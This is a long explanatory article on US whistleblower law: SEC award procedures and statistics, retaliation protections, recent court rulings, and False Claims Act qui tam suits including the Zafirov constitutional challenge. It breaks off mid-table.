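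In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that whistleblowers suing under Sarbanes-Oxley do not have to prove that their employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray wrote research for UBS on bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and he had to certify that it reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that the bank's traders were pressing him to make it more favorable, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. A jury found for him, but an appeals court had overturned the verdict because he had not proved that UBS meant to retaliate.

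Under the ruling, an employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then loses unless it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee even without the report. This helps employees, because managers rarely write down that they want revenge and can usually find another reason to fire somebody. Murray's victory did not settle his case, which began after UBS fired him in 2012. In 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again, this time because of how the judge had instructed the jury about the word "contributing".

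### Whether protection alone would be enough

Some critics would keep these protections and drop the large rewards. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants* accepts that some misconduct would never come to light without insiders, and that the law must protect them. It objects to making rewards a central means of enforcement, because they may draw employees away from internal complaint channels. European law broadly follows this approach, with a 2019 directive that requires EU countries to protect whistleblowers but does not require them to pay rewards.

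There is good evidence that legal protection can work by itself. American employers can normally fire workers for any reason, but many states have adopted an exception that forbids dismissal for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, estimate that the spread of this exception explains 14% of the fall in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. However, workers had a strong reason to report hazards because they might get hurt themselves, while an accountant who discovers that the company is deceiving its shareholders has no such reason.

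Protection can also encourage false reports, a problem that critics usually attribute to rewards. Wallmeier tested this with 147 students in Hamburg. One player, the manager, could embezzle money, and another, the employee, could report it. The manager then chose between investing in the employee, which could benefit both, and taking some of the employee's money. Under "immunity", the manager could not take money from an employee who had filed a report, true or false. Under "anonymity", the manager learned about the report only after making this choice.

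| Protection | Would report real embezzlement | Would report falsely | Managers who embezzled | Managers who invested in the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 13% | 41% | 30% |
| Anonymity | 84% | 22% | 32% | 34% |
| Immunity | 87% | 31% | 24% | 26% |
| Both | 89% | 54% | 8% | 17% |

The two protections together nearly eliminated embezzlement, but they also cut the share of reports that would have been true from about four in five without protection to about one in eight, because so few managers embezzled and so many employees reported anyway. Managers also became less willing to invest in their employees. Real laws protect false reports less than this game did, since Sarbanes-Oxley covers only employees who reasonably believe that they have seen a violation. But *Whistleblower Protection*, by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, found the same problem in a separate experiment,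 where unfounded claims made prosecutors less inclined to investigate and so weakened deterrence.

The main reply to the critics is that legal remedies seldom cover what a whistleblower loses. Suppose the engineer loses $2 million by earning $100,000 a year less for 20 years, and a court rules in her favor after five. Sarbanes-Oxley would give her $500,000 in back pay and Dodd-Frank $1 million. If she had a one-in-four chance of winning when she was deciding whether to report, the expected value of those remedies would be $125,000 or $250,000. Reinstatement would stop further losses, but few people want to return to managers who fired them, and a court order against one company cannot make its competitors hire her.

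A one-in-four chance of winning a retaliation claim may be too high an estimate. The legal scholar Richard Moberly found that in the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, fewer than 4% of employees won at the first stage, and 6.5% of those who appealed won. Some of those who lost surely had weak claims, and *Murray* has since made strong claims easier to prove.

Penalties for retaliation can be small. FREE Policy Briefs, published by a network of economic research institutes, cites the case of Jes Staley, the Barclays chief executive who ordered his security team to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The team even asked for video footage of the person who had bought the postage. In 2018 British regulators fined him £642,000, a small fraction of his pay that year, although Britain's whistleblower protection had received high ratings.

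Rewards cannot fill this gap for everyone, because they depend on the outcome of the case. If the engineer's tip earns no award, she has only a retaliation claim.

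## From tip to payment in the SEC program

In the SEC program, the chance that the engineer is paid a reward, p in the inequality, depends on a series of stages. Suppose the engineer's employer has sold shares to the public and hidden the fraud from investors, so the SEC can pursue the case.

### Filing, screening and investigation

A whistleblower reports to the SEC on Form TCR (tip, complaint or referral), which she signs under penalty of perjury. If she first gives the SEC information in some other way, such as an interview, she has 30 days to submit it on the form.

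Staff in the SEC's Division of Enforcement then screen the tip for specific, recent and credible information. An engineer who names the accounts, dates and people involved gives them something to check, while someone who writes only that a company is crooked does not. If the tip looks promising, the staff may open an investigation or add the information to one already under way.

Investigations are confidential, so she may hear nothing for years unless the staff want her help. Most investigations probably end without a case. In fiscal 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the SEC closed 1,095 matters without taking action and filed 303 standalone cases, meaning those that do not just follow an earlier judgment or conviction. It had never before published the number of closed matters, according to Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud*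 (2026). There were more than three closures for every standalone case, but this is only a rough guide to her chances, since one investigation can produce several cases and the agency's new leadership may have cleared out old files.

If the SEC wins or settles and the monetary sanctions exceed $1 million, the case becomes a covered action, eligible for award claims. The threshold applies to the amount the SEC or a court orders the violator to pay, not the amount the SEC collects. If a bankrupt violator owes $30 million and pays $400,000, the case qualifies, but the largest possible award is $120,000, or 30% of the amount collected.

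### Claiming the award

The SEC pays only whistleblowers who apply. It posts a notice of covered action on its website, and anyone who believes their information helped then has 90 days to claim an award. The engineer or her lawyer has to watch for the notice, which may appear years after she left the company.

A group of senior enforcement officials, the Claims Review Staff, reviews the applications and issues a preliminary determination recommending either a denial or an award at a particular percentage. The whistleblower can ask to see the record and has 60 days to object. The SEC's commissioners then issue a final order. She can appeal a denial to a federal appeals court within 30 days, but she cannot appeal the size of an award that falls within the 10% to 30% range.

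The SEC handles claims with an obvious defect through a shorter process called preliminary summary disposition. It issued 198 of these dispositions in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). It can also permanently bar people who file three or more frivolous claims, and it barred five that year.

### "Voluntary", "original" and "led to"

An award goes only to someone who *voluntarily* gave the SEC *original information* that *led to* a successful case. The SEC's rules give each of these terms a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech.

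Information is voluntary if the whistleblower provides it before an investigator asks about the subject. The investigator may come from the SEC, Congress, another federal authority, a state attorney general or one of the industry's self-regulatory bodies. Even a request the engineer was free to refuse ends her chance of an award, unless she had already gone to one of those other authorities unprompted. Information is not voluntary if a court order or an existing legal duty required the person to report it to the SEC. The SEC wrote the rule this way to make people come forward before investigators contact them.

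Information is original if it comes from the whistleblower's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC does not already have it from someone else. It can't come solely from a court hearing, a government report or the news, unless the whistleblower was the source. Because analysis counts, an outsider who spots impossible trading profits in public filings can qualify.

Compliance staff, auditors and officers who heard about the misconduct from others usually cannot claim an award, because dealing with such reports is part of their job, but there are exceptions. An SEC *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026), dated 23 June, granted an award to a company's chief compliance officer who had learned that a different business was running a scheme and still seeking new investors. The officer qualified because they reasonably believed that only a report to the SEC would prevent substantial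 harm to investors.

A tip can have "led to" a successful case in three ways:

- It caused the staff to open or reopen an investigation, or to look into new conduct, and the case rested at least partly on that conduct.
- It contributed significantly to an investigation that was already under way.
- The whistleblower reported inside the company, the company passed the information to the SEC, and the whistleblower sent the SEC the same information within 120 days of the internal report.

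The 120-day rule matters because most insiders complain inside the company first. The engineer can give her managers a chance to act and still have the SEC date her tip from her internal report, but only if she also files with the SEC within 120 days. If she leaves it to the company to report itself, she gets no award.

The wording also excludes some useful help. In August 2025 the SEC denied an award to a person who had given it evidence that a defendant in an existing case was misstating their finances to avoid paying. The National Law Review's *Recent SEC Whistleblower Award Denial Unnecessarily Risks Agency's Ability to Compensate Harmed* (2026) reports that the information helped the SEC recover money but had not led to the case. The article criticizes the decision as a narrow reading of the rules. One economic argument for paying people who expose hidden assets is that awards depend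 on collections, so the program would pay for itself.

### How the SEC sets the percentage

The SEC weighs seven factors when it chooses an award percentage. An *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* dated 25 June 2026, for about $20 million, shows how the SEC applies them.

| Factor | Effect | What the commissioners found |
|---|---|---|
| Significance of the information | Raises the share | It exposed a fraud that was hard to detect and prompted the investigation |
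| Assistance | Raises the share | "Extraordinary": many meetings, and help with very complex transactions |
| Law enforcement interest | Raises the share | The scheme was still harming investors |
| Use of internal compliance systems | Raises the share | The whistleblower had reported internally |
| Involvement in the wrongdoing | Lowers the share | None mentioned |
| Unreasonable delay | Lowers the share | About ten months |
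| Interference with internal compliance systems | Lowers the share | None mentioned |

The SEC redacted the percentage and the company's name, as it usually does. But on the same day, two law firms announced that they had won a client $19.95 million in a case that settled for more than $75 million (Silver Law Group, 2026). Given the date and amount, this is very likely the same award. The lawyers describe a multi-year investigation into a major financial institution that allegedly took advantage of its own retail mutual funds.

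If the SEC collected the whole settlement, the whistleblower's share was at most 26.6%. The maximum of 30% would have been at least $22.5 million, so the whistleblower received at least $2.5 million less. The ten-month delay is the only negative factor in the order and probably explains most of the difference, though the commissioners did not say how much it reduced the award.

Delay is the most common reason for a reduction. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. It cut none for interference with a company's internal systems. The engineer therefore has some reason not to wait while the fraud grows, though she cannot know in advance how much a delay would reduce her award.

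The SEC uses a simpler rule for smaller cases. Since December 2020, it has presumed a full 30% award if that would come to no more than $5 million and none of the negative factors applies. It can still pay less if the whistleblower gave only limited help or if the maximum would be against the public interest. The CFTC adopted a similar rule in 2026.

The 30% presumption applies only up to about $16.7 million in collections, so just above that line a whistleblower can receive less money for reporting a larger fraud. For example, the presumption yields $4.8 million if the SEC collects $16 million, while a 20% share of $20 million is $4 million. For awards above the line, the SEC may not lower the percentage merely because the dollar amount is large.

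A high award percentage does not guarantee a payment. The chief compliance officer was awarded the full 30%, but the SEC had collected nothing, so the payment was zero. The officer will get a share of whatever the SEC collects later.

### The Investor Protection Fund

The SEC pays awards from the Investor Protection Fund, which Congress created in 2010. The money comes from sanctions on violators, not from taxpayers or victims. By law, sanctions go into the Fund only if the SEC is not returning them to victims, and only while the Fund holds no more than $300 million. If the Fund cannot cover an award, the SEC can draw on the sanctions from the case that led to the award.

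The Fund started fiscal 2025 with $361.8 million and finished with $318.5 million. It earned $16.2 million in interest and took in no net new sanctions, as expected with a balance above the limit. The SEC granted awards of only a little over $60 million that year but paid whistleblowers $170.2 million, much of it for awards made in earlier years. The SEC deducts awards from the balance when it makes them, so these payments did not reduce the Fund by their full amount.

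The balance comfortably covers an ordinary year of awards, but a single award as large as the record $279 million would use up nearly nine-tenths of it. The Fund would then need new fines to rebuild the balance.

### Tips and awards since 2011

The table shows the program's yearly totals. The figures up to 2025 come from the SEC's reports to Congress, including its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and those for 2026 come from The Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The first year covers only seven weeks because the SEC began taking tips under its new rules in August 2011.

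| Fiscal year | Tips | Awards | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2015 | 14,100 | $54 million | 22 |
| 2016 | 4,200 | $57 million | 13 |
| 2017 | 4,500 | $50 million | 12 |
| 2018 | 5,300 | $168 million | 13 |
| 2019 | 5,200 | $60 million | 8 |
| 2020 | 6,900 | $175 million | 39 |
| 2021 | 12,200 | $564 million | 108 |
| 2022 | 12,300 | $229 million | 103 |
| 2023 | Over 18,000 | About $600 million | 68 |
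| 2024 | Over 24,000 | $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | Over $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | About 26,000 | Over $158 million | 65 |

The number of tips overstates the number of whistleblowers. Two people sent about 12,000 of the 27,000 tips in 2025 and more than 14,000 in 2024. Without theirs, tips rose from roughly 10,000 in 2024 to 15,000 in 2025, a much steeper increase than in the totals. Jarvis (2026) reported in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows* that lawyers for whistleblowers attribute a surge of tips to artificial intelligence, so some recent tips may be based more on software than on inside knowledge.

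Award totals vary widely from year to year because a few large awards dominate them. The record award made up almost half of the 2023 total. In 2026, the $20 million award and another of more than $50 million made up more than two-fifths of the total, and the other 63 people received an average of about $1.4 million each. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026) describes the larger award as a reward for information about a company that misled investors about one of its units.

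The timing within a year is just as uneven. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, an article on the advocacy site Whistleblower Network News. The site also reported that the SEC had awarded $88 million to 25 people by August. The SEC must therefore have approved awards for about 40 more people in the last weeks of the fiscal year.

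### Fewer cases and smaller sanctions

Awards depend on enforcement, and the SEC has been bringing fewer cases. The next table combines figures from The Legal 500 and the National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Sanctions ordered (headline) | Sanctions ordered (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 784 | $4.9 billion | – |
| 2024 | 583 | $8.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
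| 2025 | 456 | $17.9 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2026 | 348 | $1.095 billion | $0.86 billion |

Most of the record 2025 total, $14.9 billion, came from a single judgment over the Ponzi scheme of the Texas financier Allen Stanford, whom the SEC sued in 2009, before the award program existed. The SEC also published figures that exclude such unusual amounts, with $1.4 billion in repaid profits and interest and $1.3 billion in penalties, according to Wealth Professional's *SEC enforcement haul hits $17.9B as agency sharpens focus on retail investor*.

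The 2026 total needs a similar correction because it includes $235 million that a court treated as already satisfied in another agency's case, according to the SEC (2026). The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) puts the fall from 2025 at about 59%, but it compares the unadjusted 2026 total with the adjusted 2025 total. With both years adjusted, sanctions fell by about 68%.

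SEC Chairman Paul Atkins argues that the number of cases and the size of the sanctions are not the best measures of enforcement. The agency says it now concentrates on serious fraud and individuals, and it returned about $731 million to investors in 2026, up from $262 million the year before. Even if this focus protects investors better, it makes awards smaller, because the award formula counts only money.

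The adjusted figure also gives a rough upper limit on awards. If the SEC collected all $860 million and a whistleblower had earned an award in every case, awards on the 2026 cases would total between $86 million and $258 million. The real total will be lower, since many cases start without a whistleblower and some violators will not pay. However, a whistleblower can also earn a share of what other agencies collect in related cases. The same calculation for 2023 gives a range of $490 million to $1.47 billion.

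Awards follow sanctions by years, so whistleblowers will feel this drop only later. Most of the $158 million that the SEC awarded in 2026 was for tips about older cases. According to Outten & Golden's *A Year of Change, A Year in Review* (2026), the SEC's financial report put probable awards still to come at between $218 million and $654 million. The top of that range is three times the bottom, which suggests that the SEC simply calculated 10% and 30% of the same sanctions, about $2.2 billion. The rebound in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what a new tip is worth. An engineer who reports now has to consider how many cases the SEC will bring in the next few years.

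### Delays and denials

Even after the SEC has won a case, a whistleblower can wait years for a decision. The SEC brought a case against DWS, an asset manager, on 25 September 2023, and Desiree Fixler, a former DWS executive, applied for an award. The staff issued a preliminary determination on 19 November 2024. The commissioners decided her claim in the *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026) on 9 April 2026, just over two and a half years after the SEC brought the case. She has taken the SEC to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

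An undisputed claim moves faster. The chief compliance officer accepted the staff's recommendation of February 2026 and had a final order less than five months after it. But those months began only after an investigation, a case, a notice and a review. If the engineer's tip took three years to produce a settlement and her claim then took as long as Fixler's, she would wait five and a half years for an answer.

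In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275, so about one in seven applicants who received a final decision got an award. The engineer's chance of success is different, because some applicants file claims in cases that have nothing to do with them. The SEC most often refuses claims because the enforcement staff never received or never used the information, somebody else had supplied it first, or the applicant spoke up only after an investigator contacted them.

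### The court cases of 2026

A whistleblower who talked to the press before going to the SEC brought the most important of the 2026 appeals. According to Judge Rogers's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), John Doe gave journalists information about misconduct at a large company. SEC staff read the news reports and opened an investigation, which ended in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. The SEC accepted that his information was original and had led to the case, but refused him an award because he had not provided it voluntarily.

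A few days after the news broke, a congressional committee asked Doe for an interview and documents. Under the SEC's rule, he had to file before that request, which left him only those few days. He cooperated with Congress and later with the SEC, but he filed Form TCR more than eleven months after SEC staff first contacted him. According to Doe, nobody mentioned a possible award to him until he hired new lawyers.

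On 17 April 2026 the court upheld the SEC's finding that Doe had not qualified. It said the SEC could sensibly leave journalists off its list of acceptable recipients, because newspapers have no arrangement to pass tips to the agency. It also rejected his free-speech argument, because the rules do not punish anyone for talking to the press while or after reporting to the SEC.

Doe won on one point. He had asked the SEC to waive the rule for him, as it had done for some others, and the commissioners had refused in a footnote that merely restated the purpose of the law. The court found this inadequate, threw out the refusal and ordered the SEC to reconsider. He could still receive an award, but only if the SEC makes an exception.

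The court declined to decide whether "voluntarily" might mean "of one's own free will", because Doe had not made that argument to the SEC. Doe (2026), in *Application Directed to the Honorable John G. Roberts, Jr. for an Extension*, replies that he could hardly have made it then, because he filed his objections in December 2021 and the Supreme Court did not tell judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws until *Loper Bright* in 2024. In June, the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case. In *John Doe, Applicant v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts gave him until 20 November 2026 to ask the Supreme Court for review.

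Another whistleblower lost because she had at first reported only to her employer. In *Jane Doe v. SEC*, which the D.C. Circuit decided on 8 May 2026, an employee had filed an internal complaint, and the company had passed it to the government. She sent her information to the SEC only after it had investigated and collected a penalty. The court agreed with the SEC that she had missed the 120-day limit. It also upheld the SEC's refusal to waive the limit, because in the cases she cited, everyone who won a waiver had gone to the SEC before it acted. She too had failed to argue to the SEC that its rule was narrower than the statute, so the court did not rule on that question.

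Her case is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the program, because her complaint may well have led to everything that followed. The argument for the SEC's position is that the agency cannot easily judge who deserves credit for information that arrives through a company's lawyers, and that a direct report gives it a witness to question. The filing rule is simple and does little harm to people who know it, but most employees who complain to a manager have never heard of Form TCR.

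The same court also upheld the CFTC's refusal to pay a former trader who claimed $147 million for a tip about currency market manipulation. The court found no evidence that he was the original source of the information the agency used, according to Berg (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs CFTC Denial Of $147M Whistleblower Award*.

Other disputes over indirect reports have not produced a clear answer. In May, D.C. Circuit judges appeared split over an anonymous tipster who had not taken his information directly to the SEC, according to *Whistleblower Says SEC Rule Shift Cost Him Bounty* (Foretek, 2026). On 1 September, the court decided *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a separate case from the one about the press, but sealed its opinion, so the public cannot tell who won.

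Another challenge went to the Eleventh Circuit. The whistleblowers had published their findings and also filed Form TCR. The SEC denied them awards because its staff had found the published reports independently and opened the investigation because of them, according to the National Whistleblower Center's *The Importance of NWC's Amicus Brief in Doe v. SEC*. The center, an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, argues that a ruling for the SEC would discourage people from telling the press about matters of public interest.

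## Private lawsuits under the False Claims Act

Unlike an SEC whistleblower, someone who knows of fraud against the federal government doesn't have to wait for an agency to act. Suppose the engineer's employer had billed the Defense Department $10 million for work it never did, instead of deceiving its investors. Under the False Claims Act, she could sue the company herself, as a relator.

### From the sealed complaint to a judgment

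The whistleblower's lawyer files the complaint under seal, which hides it from the public and from her employer. Only the government receives a copy and her evidence. The Justice Department then has at least 60 days to investigate and decide whether to intervene. Judges can extend this period for good cause, and some cases stay sealed for years.

If the department intervenes, its lawyers take primary responsibility for the case. The engineer remains a party, but her earlier actions don't bind the government. If the department declines, she may continue the case alone in the government's name. The court then unseals the complaint, and her employer learns who sued.

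Clarissa Zafirov, a family doctor in Florida, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they had submitted false diagnosis codes to get higher payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. The government investigated and declined to intervene. She litigated for five more years, during which the government only filed two statements of its views, according to National Law Review's *Qui Tam Survives* (2026).

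The government can also end a case it has declined to join. It must show good cause for intervening late, and can then ask the judge to dismiss the suit over the relator's objection, if the relator has been offered a hearing. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), the Supreme Court told judges to grant such requests in "all but the most exceptional cases".

Brook Jackson lost her suit this way. In September 2020 she became a regional director at Ventavia Research Group, which ran three trial sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine. She repeatedly told her supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, and after about two weeks she also told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day. She sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor in January 2021, and the government declined to intervene. She later added a claim that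 the FDA would not have authorized the vaccine if it had known about manipulated data, and the government then intervened to have the suit dismissed.

In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026), the government argued that Jackson's claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden the FDA and other agencies with demands for evidence, according to Judge Willett's opinion. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the dismissal of her suit on 13 November 2026. On 1 December the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit that accused defense contractors of selling military spare parts at inflated prices, according to Briseño's *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit* (2026).

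The power to dismiss lets the government stop a weak suit before it creates years of work for other agencies. But the Justice Department also represents those agencies, and a relator may be accusing a company of something that an agency failed to notice or would rather not revisit. The dismissal of Jackson's case could be explained either way, and it leaves the government free to bring the same claims itself.

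Jackson also lost her claim for retaliation. The False Claims Act protects employees who take steps toward a qui tam suit or otherwise try to stop false claims. They must plausibly allege that they did so, and that the employer knew and punished them for it. The courts found that Jackson had not plausibly alleged a protected act or Ventavia's knowledge of one. Employees who complain about safety or bad records without mentioning what the government is paying for probably run the same risk.

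### What the relator receives

The engineer's employer would owe $30 million, triple the $10 million in false bills, plus a penalty for each false claim. Her share depends mainly on whether the government intervened. National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit to Weigh the Constitutionality of the False Claims Act* (2025) gives the ranges with and without intervention.

| | Relator's share | Amount from $30 million |
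|---|---|---|
| Government intervenes | 15–25% | $4.5–7.5 million |
| Government declines | 25–30% | $7.5–9 million |

Within each range, the share depends on how much the relator contributed. A relator who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees and expenses, while an SEC whistleblower usually pays a lawyer out of the award.

Penalties can outweigh the tripled loss when a company sends many small bills. The minimum penalty is now above $14,000 per claim. If the engineer's employer had billed $10 million in 200 invoices of $50,000 each, the penalties would add at least $2.8 million. If it had billed the same amount in 10,000 invoices of $1,000 each, they would add at least $140 million.

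Most successful cases end in a settlement, often for less than triple damages. The Justice Department accepts a lower multiple from companies that report themselves, cooperate or fire the people responsible. If the engineer's employer settled for double damages of $20 million and the government had joined the case, she would receive $3 million to $5 million.

A larger share partly compensates a relator for the work and risk of going on alone. In the middle of each range, the engineer would receive $6 million with the government's help and $8.25 million without it. If she had an 80% chance of winning with the government, she would need a 58% chance alone for the same expected reward. Her lawyer, who usually works for part of the reward, would also have to pay for years of litigation against a company with far more money. This gives lawyers a reason to drop weak cases when the government declines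 to join.

### Being first, with something new

The first relator to file blocks anyone else from bringing a suit about essentially the same fraud while that case is pending. A relator who waits too long can therefore end up with no award, whereas waiting too long to report to the SEC can reduce an award.

In 2026 a Florida court applied this first-to-file rule to a suit against Theken Companies, a medical device maker accused of disguising kickbacks as royalties. The relators, who sued about four years after leaving the company, claimed more than $118 million in damages and penalties. The judge dismissed the claim because somebody else had already sued over a similar scheme, according to *Middle District Of Florida Grants Motion To Dismiss*, a Mondaq article by the company's lawyers. The judge also rejected their claim that Theken had retaliated by getting prosecutors to charge them with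 crimes, because the act did not cover retaliation against former employees.

Because new complaints are sealed, the engineer cannot check whether a colleague has filed first, and she could spend months preparing a case that is already barred. The bar lifts if a court dismisses the first suit on procedural grounds. The Supreme Court held in *Kellogg Brown & Root v. Carter* (2015) that such a suit is no longer pending, so it does not block a later one.

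A judge must dismiss a relator's suit if its allegations have already come out through certain channels, such as news reports and federal hearings, unless the government opposes dismissal or the relator is an original source of the information. This prevents people from collecting awards for repeating published allegations, while an insider whose own evidence led to the publicity can still sue.

Outsiders can also sue if they use data to identify possible fraud that nobody has yet alleged. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced an initiative for "data miners" who file qui tam complaints. Their suits may account for part of the recent growth in filings, so that growth doesn't necessarily mean more insiders are coming forward.

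### The record total for 2025

Whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, up from 980 the year before, while the government opened 401 investigations itself. The National Law Review reports that the Justice Department had received more than 780 qui tam suits by just past the middle of fiscal 2026. The department announced settlements and judgments of more than $6.8 billion for fiscal 2025, the highest total in the act's history, and more than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total, which is why economists who study the act's effect on fraud often look at Medicare.

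The government hasn't collected all of this money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments under appeal, such as one for $1.6 billion against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. The Janssen judgment and another for $948.8 million against the pharmacy company Omnicare make up more than a third of the total.

The government awarded relators over $330 million in fiscal 2025, according to Chou, McElroy and McGuinness (2026). That is about 6% of the $5.3 billion headline figure, below the usual minimum share of 15%. At shares of 15% to 30%, $330 million would correspond to recoveries of only $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. The rest may still arrive, since the government may agree on a relator's share, or receive the money, in a later year. But $5.3 billion isn't a reliable measure of what relators' suits brought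 in that year.

The department says that both the cases it joined and those it declined produced significant recoveries. The relators in the Janssen case had gone on without the government, so declined cases made up at least 30% of the qui tam total on paper. That share is unusually high, because over the act's modern history the great majority of qui tam money has come from cases the government joined.

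Intervention may not produce most of that money, because the department chooses which cases to join after investigating them and presumably prefers strong evidence and large losses. Some declined cases would have failed with any lawyer. The comparison is better evidence of how well the department picks cases than of how much its help increases recoveries.

The department has not always defended what relators won without its help. In August 2025 it told the Third Circuit, the appeals court hearing the Janssen case, that the trial judge had made several legal errors and that the case should be reconsidered, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. If the court agrees, the record total will shrink by almost a quarter.

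### Whether private citizens may sue for the United States

Janssen and other defendants have also challenged the constitutionality of qui tam suits. Article II of the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, requires the president to take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and sets out how "Officers of the United States" must be appointed. Critics argue that suing on behalf of the United States is an executive act, which Congress cannot give to private people whom the president neither chose nor controls.

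Justice Clarence Thomas revived this argument in his 2023 dissent in *Polansky*, writing that qui tam suits exist in a "constitutional Twilight Zone". Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett agreed with the majority about dismissals but wrote that the Court should consider the constitutional question "in an appropriate case".

The defendants in Zafirov's suit took up the argument in February 2024. On 30 September Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle became the first judge to hold the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. She applied the Supreme Court's two-part test, under which an officer is someone who exercises significant authority under federal law and holds a "continuing" position established by law. She reasoned that a relator has significant authority because others with similar enforcement powers, such as special prosecutors, count as officers. She found the position continuing because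 the "office of relator" exists whether or not anyone fills it. No one had appointed Zafirov to that office, so Mizelle dismissed the case.

Supporters of qui tam replied that Congress had passed similar laws in the founding era, when many of the Constitution's authors were still in public life. Mizelle was not persuaded. She drew on Thomas's dissent and a 1989 Justice Department memo by William Barr, who later became attorney general, according to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*.

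The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, reversed her on 1 September 2026. In *United States v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), Judge Branch based the opinion on the second part of the test and concluded that relators hold no continuing position. Their role ends with the case, and they may bring several cases in a year or none. They receive a single payment that depends on winning, instead of a salary.

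Branch relied on two nineteenth-century cases. In one, the Supreme Court had held that a surgeon who examined pension applicants for a fee was not an officer, because he might do fifty examinations in a year or none. In the other, it had said the same of a merchant whom customs officials called in to value particular shipments.

The defendants' best counterexample was the independent counsel, a prosecutor whom judges appointed to investigate a particular matter. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court treated the counsel as an officer although the job was temporary. Branch answered that an independent counsel drew public pay, and that a successor took over the work if the counsel resigned. A relator who gives up leaves no vacancy to fill, and if a relator dies, the relator's estate carries on the claim.

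This reasoning settles less than the result suggests. The court didn't decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it only assumed that a test for government employees applied to them at all. It also left two of the defendants' arguments undecided and sent them back to the district court:

- Under the Vesting Clause, they argue that the power to sue for the United States belongs to the president alone.
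- Under the Take Care Clause, they argue that the president has too little supervision of relators.

Neither argument depends on whether a relator's position is temporary, because a person who holds executive power for a single case still holds it. The strongest reply to the Take Care Clause argument is that the government controls qui tam suits, since it can take them over or have them dismissed almost at will. The department's power to end Jackson's case is therefore also one of the better defenses of Zafirov's. If Congress made relators more independent of the government, Congress would strengthen the constitutional case against them.

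The defendants had until 16 October to ask for a rehearing and until 30 November to ask the Supreme Court for review, according to *Tick Tock* (Sievert, Harris and colleagues, 2026). The Court takes a case only if four justices agree, and three have so far shown interest. The Fifth, Sixth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits had already upheld the provisions. The Court is now less likely to take the case, according to the National Law Review, because no appeals courts disagree and part of the dispute is still undecided.

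On 12 November the Eleventh Circuit applied its ruling to another suit, which accuses the owners of a construction company of defrauding a program for disadvantaged small businesses, and sent that suit back to the lower court (Minsky, 2026, *11th Circ. Revives Fla. Small Biz Qui Tam After Key Ruling*). A day later, Judge Willett wrote separately in Jackson's case to question whether Congress could authorize private people to bring the nation's claims, according to A Plebe's Site's *Suing the Government in the Government's Name* (2026), a blog post critical of his view. Two of his colleagues, Judges James Ho and Stuart Kyle Duncan, had already urged the Fifth Circuit to revisit its 2001 decision upholding the provisions.

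The question is also before two other appeals courts. A judge in Ohio paused a False Claims Act case so that the Sixth Circuit could consider the question, according to Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Hears Oral Argument In Landmark Constitutional Challenge*, an article by the lawyers for Zafirov's opponents. The Third Circuit has heard argument in the Janssen appeal, which Mondaq's *The Eleventh Circuit Overturns The Zafirov Decision On FCA Qui Tam Constitutionality* describes as involving the largest judgment ever in a case that the government declined. The court has since referred the parties to mediation, so they may settle before it rules.

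So far the Justice Department has defended relators. It intervened in Zafirov's case only to argue that the provisions are constitutional, and in other cases it has done the same or filed briefs. It has a practical reason to do so, because relators' suits produced more than three-quarters of the 2025 total. If the critics won, the government could still bring its own suits. Relators who proceed without the government would lose the most, as Mizelle dismissed Zafirov's case because Zafirov was pursuing it alone.

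### A lawsuit compared with an award

The SEC program does not raise this constitutional problem, because the agency brings every case itself.

| | SEC award | Qui tam lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The SEC | The relator, though the Justice Department may take over |
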